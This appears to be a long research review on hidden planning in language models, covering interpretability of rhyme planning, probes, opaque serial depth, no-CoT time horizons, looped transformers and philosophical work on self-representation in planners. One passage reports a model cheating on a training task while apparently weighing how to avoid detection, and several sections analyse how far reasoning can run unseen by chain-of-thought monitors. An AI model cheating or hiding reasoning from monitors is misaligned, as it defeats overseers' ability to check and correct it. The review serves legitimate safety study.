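Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports clearer signs of backward planning in Claude. At the start of a line, the researchers swapped the planned rhyme word for another, and the whole line changed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the method they used to find the word. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the method identifies a pattern of activity that tends, across many texts, to make the model write that token, immediately or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns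 are active at a time. When the researchers removed the active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but it rhymed much worse than a much smaller model, and its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

Anthropic compares these patterns to the way some people think in words without saying them aloud. If the comparison holds, hidden planning may sometimes resemble inner speech, which would make it a form of verbal reasoning. But the method links every pattern to a token, so its results would look like words even if the patterns stood for concepts. One pattern for "France" helped Claude answer questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests something more like a concept. Rhyming is also an unusual case because the goal is a word. Either way, the model does not have to write the plan out.

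### Longer tasks

Hidden plans are harder to find when a task takes many steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models while they wrote chains of thought for 12 kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A probe for the final answer did little better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, then its accuracy rose above 90 per cent. On easier tasks, probes could sometimes give a rough indication of the answer early on. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly prepare the next step, without a precise plan for the whole solution.

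A model could still have a plan, though, even if researchers do not find the answer represented early. Someone who sets out to count the coins in a jar has a plan but does not yet know the total. Similarly, a model might represent the procedure of checking each digit in turn without representing the result. To rule this out, researchers would need to look for the procedure as well as the answer.

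*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for future actions, rather than answers, in a model's activations. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, running as an agent in a navigation task. Using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, the best probe identified the next move 66 per cent of the time. Activations from before the reasoning gave better results for a sequence of five moves, but the probe recovered the whole sequence only 7.3 per cent of the time.

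Guessing five moves at random, with four options for each, would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because sensible routes often repeat a direction. The result also comes from probes, so it does not show that the agent used this information to choose its moves.

Models also show signs of unwritten thinking about consequences in more realistic tasks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and descriptions of its activations indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. Such thinking could be part of a hidden plan only if it influenced what the model did next, which the descriptions alone cannot establish. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and looks for other evidence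 before fully trusting them.

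## How much planning can a model do before it must write out its steps?

Current language models can solve some planning puzzles without writing anything down, but they fail at many that take a person only a minute or two. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit, which is the best argument that some planning requires verbal reasoning. The limit depends on the model's architecture, and some newer designs could raise it a great deal.

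### The argument from serial depth

Ten people can count the books in a library faster than one person can, because they can divide up the shelves. They can't finish a treasure hunt much faster, because each clue leads to the next. Computer scientists call the counting parallel work and the treasure hunt serial work. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a huge amount of parallel work in each forward pass but only a limited amount of serial work. The argument then runs:

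1. In one forward pass, a transformer can perform only a limited number of successive steps.
2. Some planning problems need more successive steps than that, however much work happens in parallel.
3. A transformer can carry a result from the end of one pass to the start of the next only by writing a token.
4. Therefore, a transformer must write out intermediate steps to solve those problems.

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can compute before it must write a token. The model keeps its activations from earlier tokens and uses them when processing later ones, but this information moves only to higher layers. A result from layer 20 at one token can reach layer 21 at the next token, but not layer 5. Only a written token takes information from the last layer back to the first, where a new round of computation can begin.

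### Does planning have to be serial?

The claim that some planning is unavoidably serial rests on a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis. They studied Markov decision processes, problems where each action can lead to several situations with known probabilities and rewards. The two-step task is a small example. People usually solve longer ones by working backwards. They find the value of each situation at the last move, use those values to find the best choice at the move before, and so on, so a problem with 100 moves takes 100 rounds.

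A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that if any such problem is unavoidably serial, meaning that parallel work can't speed it up much, then finding the best policy is too.

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard to parallelize. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the conjecture widely believed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also presents the difficulty of replacing serial work with parallel work as a belief among complexity theorists, not a theorem.

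A proof would still not cover all planning, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that a fast parallel method exists when the result of every action is certain. Suppose a delivery robot has a complete map. It can find the best two-link route between every pair of points at once, then join pairs of those into the best four-link routes, then eight, and so on. Ten rounds of joining are enough for routes of about a thousand links. The method fails when chance is involved, because the best early choices depend on the values of all the situations that might follow, and the planner has to work out those values first. It is also impractical for chess, which involves no chance but has far too many positions to list.

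The theory also describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger, but it does not give the size at which a particular model will fail. It covers finding the best possible policy in the hardest cases, whereas someone planning a holiday needs only a decent plan for an ordinary case. A model may therefore get further than the theory suggests, but it may also fail much sooner, because training may not find an efficient method even where one exists.

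### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way to measure how much serial work a model can do out of sight. They treat the network as a circuit, which breaks a calculation into simple operations such as adding two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. The depth of a network f is:

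depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The definition allows only circuits of reasonable size, because a giant table of ready-made answers could otherwise make a long computation look short. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through anything people can read, such as a written token.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

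1. Every unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. Every unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the results (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations in all.

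For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These figures apply to the longest text each model can handle, but doubling the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound, which is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T for a text of T tokens. Each step is a single operation like an addition, so 11,662 steps may amount to only a few steps of reasoning.

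The totals also depend on the counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues let one gate perform any operation on two 32-bit values, so a circuit can merge several steps into one. Under their rules, the 26 layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model have a combined depth of at most 1,922, less than half the earlier figure for the whole model. Models can be meaningfully compared only under the same rules.

Deciding what counts as readable is harder, because training a model to solve difficult problems can make its chain of thought less like ordinary language. Sheffield and colleagues set three conditions for a readable point. The model's initial training must have made the point's outputs something people can understand, such as text or code. Developers must not have added outputs with other meanings, or altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data.

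Under these conditions, a developer can work out a model's depth before training it. But a chain of thought still counts as readable even if it turns to gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with a low score therefore has short hidden computation, but people may not be able to follow its written reasoning.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation, where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each activation vector and S the length of the text in tokens:

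depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers and 4,096 values per vector, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. They found no open model that writes out a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Most of the extra serial computation in reasoning models has come from writing more text.

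### Designs with longer hidden computation

In standard transformers, only tokens can carry results back to the first layer, but this is not true of every network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare three designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in each activation vector, and N the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | Where hidden results can go | Opaque serial depth grows in line with |
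|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Up to the next layer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up to the next layer, or across to the next token | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | From the last layer back to the first, at every reasoning step | L × N × (log T + log D) |

Suppose a transformer and a recurrent network each have 100 layers and 4,096 values per vector, and the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. The transformer's depth rises by about 45 per cent, while the recurrent network's rises about 900-fold. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, are exceptions. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba's calculation has an equivalent form that runs mostly in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

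The best-known example of continuous latent reasoning is Meta's Coconut. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input. A thousand such steps would give the 60-layer model described above a depth of 4.9 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read these activations, but note that people may be able to decode some of them into words. Even if they can, the model can keep reasoning without writing anything, so the serial-depth argument does not apply to it.

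A looped transformer is a more modest change. It sends activations through the same layers several times before producing each token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times. A third model let researchers choose the number of loops each time they ran it. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stopped improving much after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematics and programming problems kept rising. This is roughly what we would expect if looping mainly helps with problems that have many successive steps.

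A model can also write down its plans without using words. In *iCLP*, Chen and Niu (2026) had a language model summarise worked solutions as step-by-step plans, then compressed each plan into a few symbols from a codebook of 2,048. They trained other models to write these symbols before each step of reasoning, which was still in ordinary language. On two sets of mathematics problems, the trained models' accuracy was on average more than 10 per cent higher than that of the originals.

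The serial-depth argument shows, at most, that a standard transformer must store intermediate results in tokens. Those tokens are usually words because developers train models on human writing, but the argument doesn't require them to be.

### No-CoT time horizons

Depth limits what a design could do, but trained models may fall well short of that limit. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures what models actually manage. The researchers gave 43 sets of test questions to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and prevented them from writing any reasoning before their answers. They compared each model's success rate with the time a person needs for the same questions. Some of those times were measured, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

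The success rate falls as questions get longer, and the researchers fitted a curve to the decline. One can write it as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, s is how steeply success falls, and h is the no-CoT time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled roughly every 373 days, though the data were compatible with a doubling time from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found that horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later progress came from written reasoning.

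A three-minute horizon may involve less than three minutes of planning, because some of the questions test factual recall, and a person may spend much of the time reading or doing arithmetic that a network can do in parallel. But Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when forced to answer immediately.

### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

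The researchers extrapolated their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has probably already passed that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

The range is wide because the test had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of questions, and there were too few long tasks to show the task length at which it stops succeeding. The curve fitted to the short-answer questions alone has a horizon of 2.5 hours but is nearly flat (s is 0.276). Taken literally, it implies that Astra, without writing anything down, would solve about 40 per cent of tasks that take a person ten hours but only 80 per cent of those that take one minute.

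The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions to balance the ten that Astra had almost fully solved. The imaginary sets had tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and the researchers assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the horizon to about 19 minutes and steepened the curve, which now implies success on about 13 per cent of ten-hour tasks.

One commenter asked what other evidence justifies these zeros if the fitted curve does not predict them. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to tasks a model always solves is also uninformative, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail at much longer versions. They acknowledged that the method is not very principled.

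The reply is persuasive for tasks that take days but less so for tasks that take two or four hours, because the data don't rule out some success on those. The estimate also depends heavily on which sets are included. With three imaginary sets at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the typical estimate is 43 minutes and the plausible range extends to about 5 hours. Adding no imaginary sets and leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly solved gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low. The evidence for a horizon of at least roughly 8 minutes is much stronger than the evidence for any upper limit.

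### Results on planning puzzles

Results on individual puzzles are more useful than the overall horizon for studying planning. Astra had to answer each puzzle with a single token. The last column gives the puzzle length, measured as the time a human needs to solve it, at which Astra succeeds half the time after correcting for guessing.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
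| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |

All three horizons are far below Astra's overall range. Astra can answer some 30-minute questions in one pass, but it cannot do 30 minutes' worth of planning in one pass, at least on puzzles like these. The comparison between the two models is imperfect because Astra had a different prompt, which included an instruction to answer from immediate recall.

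The Tower of London is the clearest test of planning here, since solving it normally means working out a sequence of moves. But the standard version has only 36 possible positions, so Astra may have memorized some of the answers. Chess puzzles can be solved by recognizing patterns, and sudoku involves deduction more than choosing actions. To find out whether Astra represents later moves while it picks the first, researchers would have to alter its activations, as others did with Leela's chess network.

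The gains on other reasoning tasks were just as uneven. Astra scored 92 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. On the test's harder successor, Astra scored 55 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 1 per cent. The gain was smaller on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle played on a grid, where the score rose from 3 to 15 per cent.

Subramani tested the length of hidden reasoning more directly, with questions that chain several facts together. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies that city less directly than the last.

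| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the same, but with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani asked each version 20 or 50 times, so the difference between 70 and 62 per cent may be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Each extra link is easy, and a person who knew the facts could probably answer the longest version within two minutes. On another test in the main study, Astra did much better, following chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. The need to recall uncommon facts may explain the difference. In either case, the number of successive steps seems to limit hidden reasoning more than the time a person would need does.

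### Is looping responsible?

Shortly before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with a larger number of ordinary layers.

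The factor of two may understate the jump from Astra's immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. They consider greater depth a plausible reason why Astra's chain of thought reveals less than earlier models' did. Raschka is doubtful, and credits Astra's abilities mainly to better training and data. On this view, a more capable model writes shorter chains of thought because it makes fewer mistakes.

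Subramani replies that greater intelligence does not explain how a model fits more steps into one pass, and proposes that looping helps more than the depth figure suggests. An ordinary transformer cannot retrieve a fact stored in its early layers if the need for that fact arises only in the later layers. A second loop runs the early layers again, so the model has another chance to retrieve it. This would explain Astra's success with chained facts, but it is still a hypothesis. Other experiments that Raschka describes offer some support, because reusing layers improved models' results on multi-step mathematics without increasing how much information they stored.

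Better training and changes in architecture may both help models reason without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity, meaning the model predicts text better after its initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and argues that architecture can add to it. If lower perplexity does improve this ability, hidden reasoning will probably lengthen even if developers keep using ordinary transformers.

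No comparable estimates seem to exist yet for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. To test looping directly, researchers could train a looped model and an unlooped one on the same data with the same amount of computation, then compare how well they solve planning puzzles without writing out their steps.

### Written steps as working memory

When a problem is too long for one forward pass, a model has to write down whatever its later passes will need. For a Tower of London puzzle, that might be "red is now on green, and blue is free to move". The note works like the digits a child carries when adding long numbers. It counts as verbal reasoning because it is in words, but it describes balls and pegs, not the model. A program like MuZero stores the same kind of information as numbers in its search tree.

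A chain of thought may correct itself without reflecting on its own reasoning. In Raschka's example, a model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7. The model has rejected a pair of numbers, but it would be reflecting on its reasoning if it had also written that starting with two equal numbers was a poor way to search.

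## Must a planner represent itself?

Planning does not in general require self-representation. A planner can predict the results of its actions, including actions it will choose later, without any internal state that represents the planner itself. It may need to represent itself when something could damage, copy or alter its decision-making machinery and its designers have not built in a way to handle that.

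The argument that every planner must represent itself goes like this:

1. A planner has to predict the effects of its actions.
2. Those effects depend partly on the planner's own state and on what it does later.
3. To predict something, a planner must represent whatever that thing depends on.
4. Therefore, a planner must represent its own state and its later choices, and so must represent itself.

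The first two premises are true of almost any planner. A delivery robot must take its battery into account to predict whether it will reach a customer, and the value of each turn on its route depends on the turns that follow. But a stored battery level is not self-representation, and the planner can use it just as it uses the height of a bridge. The part of the argument about the planner's later choices is more serious.

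### Predicting one's own later choices

Suppose the robot can cross a river by a bridge, which takes 30 seconds, or a tunnel, which takes 25. From the end of the bridge, two streets lead to the customer, one taking 40 seconds and the other 70. From the end of the tunnel, the two streets take 50 and 55 seconds. The robot calculates:

- Bridge: 30 + min(40, 70) = 70 seconds
- Tunnel: 25 + min(50, 55) = 75 seconds

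The robot takes the bridge. This is the right choice only if it then takes the 40-second street, so the calculation depends on a later decision. But the robot handles that decision by picking the smaller number, just as the lookahead formula for model-based choice uses the value of the best action in each later situation. The result would be the same if a different robot took over at the end of the bridge, provided it also chose the quickest street.

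"Min" describes the best thing to do from a given point, not what the robot will do, so it isn't even a tiny representation of the robot. The two match only if the robot runs the same calculation again when it gets there, and that assumption can fail. If a software update is about to make the robot avoid the 40-second street, the bridge route will take 100 seconds and the tunnel is better. The third premise is therefore too strong, because a planner can rely on a fact about its future self without representing it, as long as the fact stays true.

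### The shopper with the torn sack

Philosophers have a different reason for thinking that agents must represent themselves. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with a torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap of the counter. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

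Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped searching because he came to believe "I am making a mess", and a belief that replaced "I" with some other description of him would not explain this as well. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. He imagines two lost campers who believe every sentence in the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. A camper who knows every trail but not her own position cannot plan a way out.

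By 1986, Perry was arguing that some thoughts concern the thinker without representing the thinker. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he says he never claimed that nobody can act without a thought containing something like the word "I", though many readers took him to mean this. In the paper, a man in a bar sees a waiter put down a full mug of beer. The man learns something about himself, that he has a beer in front of him, and reaches for it. He needs no inner word or idea for himself, because anyone with arms and lips who sees a mug in front of them can drink from it by making the same movements.

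Perry still defends the role of words like "I" and "now" in explaining actions to other people. If Jane dashes out of her office saying that a meeting starts "now", her office-mate can see why she left. If she had said "at noon", he could have inferred only that she would leave at some point that day.

Ruth Millikan published a critique of Perry in 1990 that Cappelen and Dever call early and powerful in *Understanding 'I'*. In their 2013 book, *The Inessential Indexical*, they deny that action requires first-person thoughts. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), they give the example of François, who is about to be shot. He believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. François ducks. On their view, this explanation is complete without the belief "I am François".

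To explain how thoughts about François could make this particular body move, Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. When an intention matches something in the inventory, the agent acts, and otherwise the intention has no effect. They offer this only as one way action could work. In another of their examples, an absent-minded chief executive never keeps track of where anything is, because his assistants bring him whatever he wants.

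The reviewer of *The Inessential Indexical* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the book does not discuss deliberation. When several actions are in the inventory, a person compares them and forms an intention, and what she intends seems to be her own action. If Margo decides to play tennis, she intends that she herself will play. This objection is more persuasive for people than for planners in general. A robot choosing between a bridge and a tunnel compares routes, and its choice moves its own wheels because its planner is connected to no others.

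### A map with a "you are here" marker

A delivery robot's map might include a dot that shows the robot's position. The dot looks like a representation of the robot, but it works because of how engineers have connected it. The sensors move the dot, the search for a route starts from it, and the wheels follow the route. Similarly, the "you are here" marker on a printed map in a shopping centre is correct because somebody fixed the map to the right wall.

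In terms of Perry's later view, the dot concerns the robot without representing it. The robot can use the dot to answer the lost camper's question, "Where am I?", but not the shopper's question, "Who is making the mess?"

The second question can arise when a robot receives information about itself from another source. Suppose every robot in a fleet receives a shared map showing that robot 12 is blocking a doorway. Robot 12 reads the map and waits for robot 12 to move. It will wait indefinitely, much as Perry kept circling the counter.

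An engineer could prevent this by having the software delete each robot's own entry before the planner reads the map. The planner would then need no representation of itself. The robot could instead detect that entry 12 moves whenever its wheels turn and treat that entry as itself, which would be self-representation.

### An ideal planner outside its world

The clearest example of a powerful planner with no self-representation is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out the rule by which it chooses an action. In slightly simplified notation:

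a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ over (o_k, r_k) … max over a_m of Σ over (o_m, r_m) of [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m.

At each step, from the current step k to the final step m, AIXI takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Each program q, run on a universal computer U, is a possible environment that takes in AIXI's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI gives more weight to programs with a shorter length in bits, ℓ(q), so simpler environments count for more. If only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12, the shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80 per cent of the total.

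The rest of the formula is lookahead. AIXI averages over what might happen after each action and assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. Its future choices appear only as further maximisations, which play the same role as the "min" in the river example.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its full calculation. Under some assumptions, though, it does reasonably well in every environment a computer can simulate. It therefore counts strongly against the claim that planning as such requires self-representation.

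But AIXI is also outside the world it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking they are part of the game's simulation. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on.

### The anvil problem

AIXI models every environment as a program that takes in an action and returns a result. Such a program can describe an anvil falling on a computer and the screen going dark, but not that the crushed computer chose the actions. *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who pointed out this problem, as predicting that both AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

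This prediction does not follow from the formula alone. AIXI also considers programs in which the screen stays dark and the reward stays at zero after the anvil falls. If it gave those programs enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. But it would have difficulty getting evidence for them, since it cannot learn from being destroyed.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) discusses a remedy that Hutter suggested, in which a person watches AIXI and reduces its reward as it begins to lift the anvil. This might well keep AIXI away from anvils. But AIXI would still be confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories, so it would be careful only because it expected a punishment. It might have no reason to be careful around an anvil when it expected no punishment.

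Commenters on the essay suggested ways AIXI might learn about the danger. One imagined it running on several machines in different places, all sharing data. If one machine were destroyed, AIXI could no longer observe or act in that place, so it could learn to protect the others. This seems right, and a good predictor might extrapolate to the loss of the last machine. Another commenter pointed out that watching an identical AIXI be destroyed would help less, because the watcher's own observations would continue.

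People do not start with an understanding of death either. One commenter said that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' supervision. Bensinger agreed that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death but eventually developed one. The anvil problem therefore shows that a planner with no self-model may misunderstand some dangers, perhaps fatally, but not that it cannot plan.

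Wyeth and Hutter examined an obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions along with its observations, so the same laws can explain both. They proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back, if an adversary chooses the actions. After a standard adjustment to its probabilities, it learns to predict any deterministic environment. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the action sequences that prevent learning, so it remains open whether the repair works.

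### Planning from inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI to introduce a wider problem they call embedded agency. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clear boundary across which she sends actions and receives observations. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

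A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy herself, so she can have only a partial model of herself. Demski and Garrabrant say that the agent must appear somewhere in its own model, because it cannot fully separate the world from itself. This is true if the model has to describe the world accurately, but a robot's street map can leave out the robot's processor and still be good enough to find a route.

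Self-knowledge can even make planning harder. In an example called the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it already knows that it will take the $5, what would happen if it took the $10? One common method is to calculate the probability of each result given the action:

P(result | action) = P(result and action) / P(action)

For an action that the agent is certain it won't take, this gives 0/0, which has no value.

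An agent that reasons by logic can make a worse mistake. Suppose it knows its own program and searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
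3. So the agent can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that any system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself.
5. The agent therefore proves P, given enough time, and takes the $5.

AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as free inputs and never tries to deduce which one it will take. The delivery robot avoids it the same way when it compares the bridge with the tunnel. A planner that represents itself in enough detail to predict its own choices needs another way to consider the options it will reject.

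### Trusting a later self

Someone driving to a new city may plan the route but not every step they will take on arrival. They trust their future self to work out the rest. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general requirement as trusting a future self to pursue one's goals intelligently, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares wrote about this in 2015 under the name Vingean reflection. The requirement also applies to an agent that builds a more capable successor, since the agent would have little need for a successor whose every choice it could predict.

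Standard Bayesian decision theory is not much help, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future self will choose rationally, it already knows what it will choose.

Proof might seem a better basis for trust. Suppose a robot's software installs an upgrade only if it can prove that the upgraded robot will never block a fire exit. The upgraded robot will follow a plan only after proving that the plan keeps the exits clear. The old software cannot check those plans in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the new software proves is true.

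If both versions use the same proof system, the system must be able to prove, for every statement P, that if it proves P then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every statement, including "this plan keeps the exit clear" for a plan that blocks it, which would make its proofs useless. The old software could prove that whatever an upgrade proves is true if the upgrade used a weaker proof system, but then each upgrade's proof system would have to be weaker than the one before.

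Conversely, agents that trust their future selves without grounds can put off a task forever, because they always expect to do it later.

Researchers call the problem with proof the Löbian obstacle. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found some limited ways around it. By 2019, according to Demski and Garrabrant, the results still covered only restricted kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for an outcome above some threshold instead of the best one.

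Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of how an agent can reason about agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's guarantees do not apply if its environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI does not belong to the class of environments it considers. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a solution called reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, and it gives a random answer where a definite one would cause a contradiction.

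A version of AIXI with such an oracle can reason about agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter say this approach neatly resolves the problems they studied in joint AIXI. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. They also discuss Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment. It looks only one step ahead and predicts its later choices, whereas AIXI calculates them by maximising.

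Other researchers have moved further from AIXI. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy discusses a theory she and Alex Appel developed to explain how an agent could learn about a world that includes the agent. The theory builds on their method for analysing agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

These results matter most for agents that rewrite themselves and need good reason to trust the outcome. A robot crossing a river also relies on its own future choices, but it simply assumes that it will keep choosing the quickest street, which is usually true.

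### The good regulator theorem

Another argument for self-representation starts from the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. By this argument, a planner that regulates its own behaviour must contain a model of itself.

In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy:

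H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If cold and hot days are equally common, a heater that runs only on cold days keeps a greenhouse mild every day, so the entropy is zero. A heater that always runs makes it mild on half the days and scorching on the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system always responds to the same state in the same way. They call this mapping from states to responses a model. It is a very weak model, because the regulator does not have to predict anything or represent how the system works.

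The theorem also concerns the system being regulated, which does not include the regulator. One could redraw the boundary to include the regulator, for example because the heater sometimes overheats. A good regulator might then have to respond to the heater's temperature, but a simple safety switch can do that. The control-theory principle that Chai and Railton cite also requires a model of the regulator's own power, but a table of how much each heater setting warms the greenhouse would provide one. Like a battery reading, such a table does not represent the regulator itself.

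### Damage, copies and upgrades

A planner needs a self-model to avoid damage only if it has to discover the danger itself. Engineers can mark a staircase as impassable or give an empty battery a value of zero, and ordinary lookahead will then steer the robot away from both.

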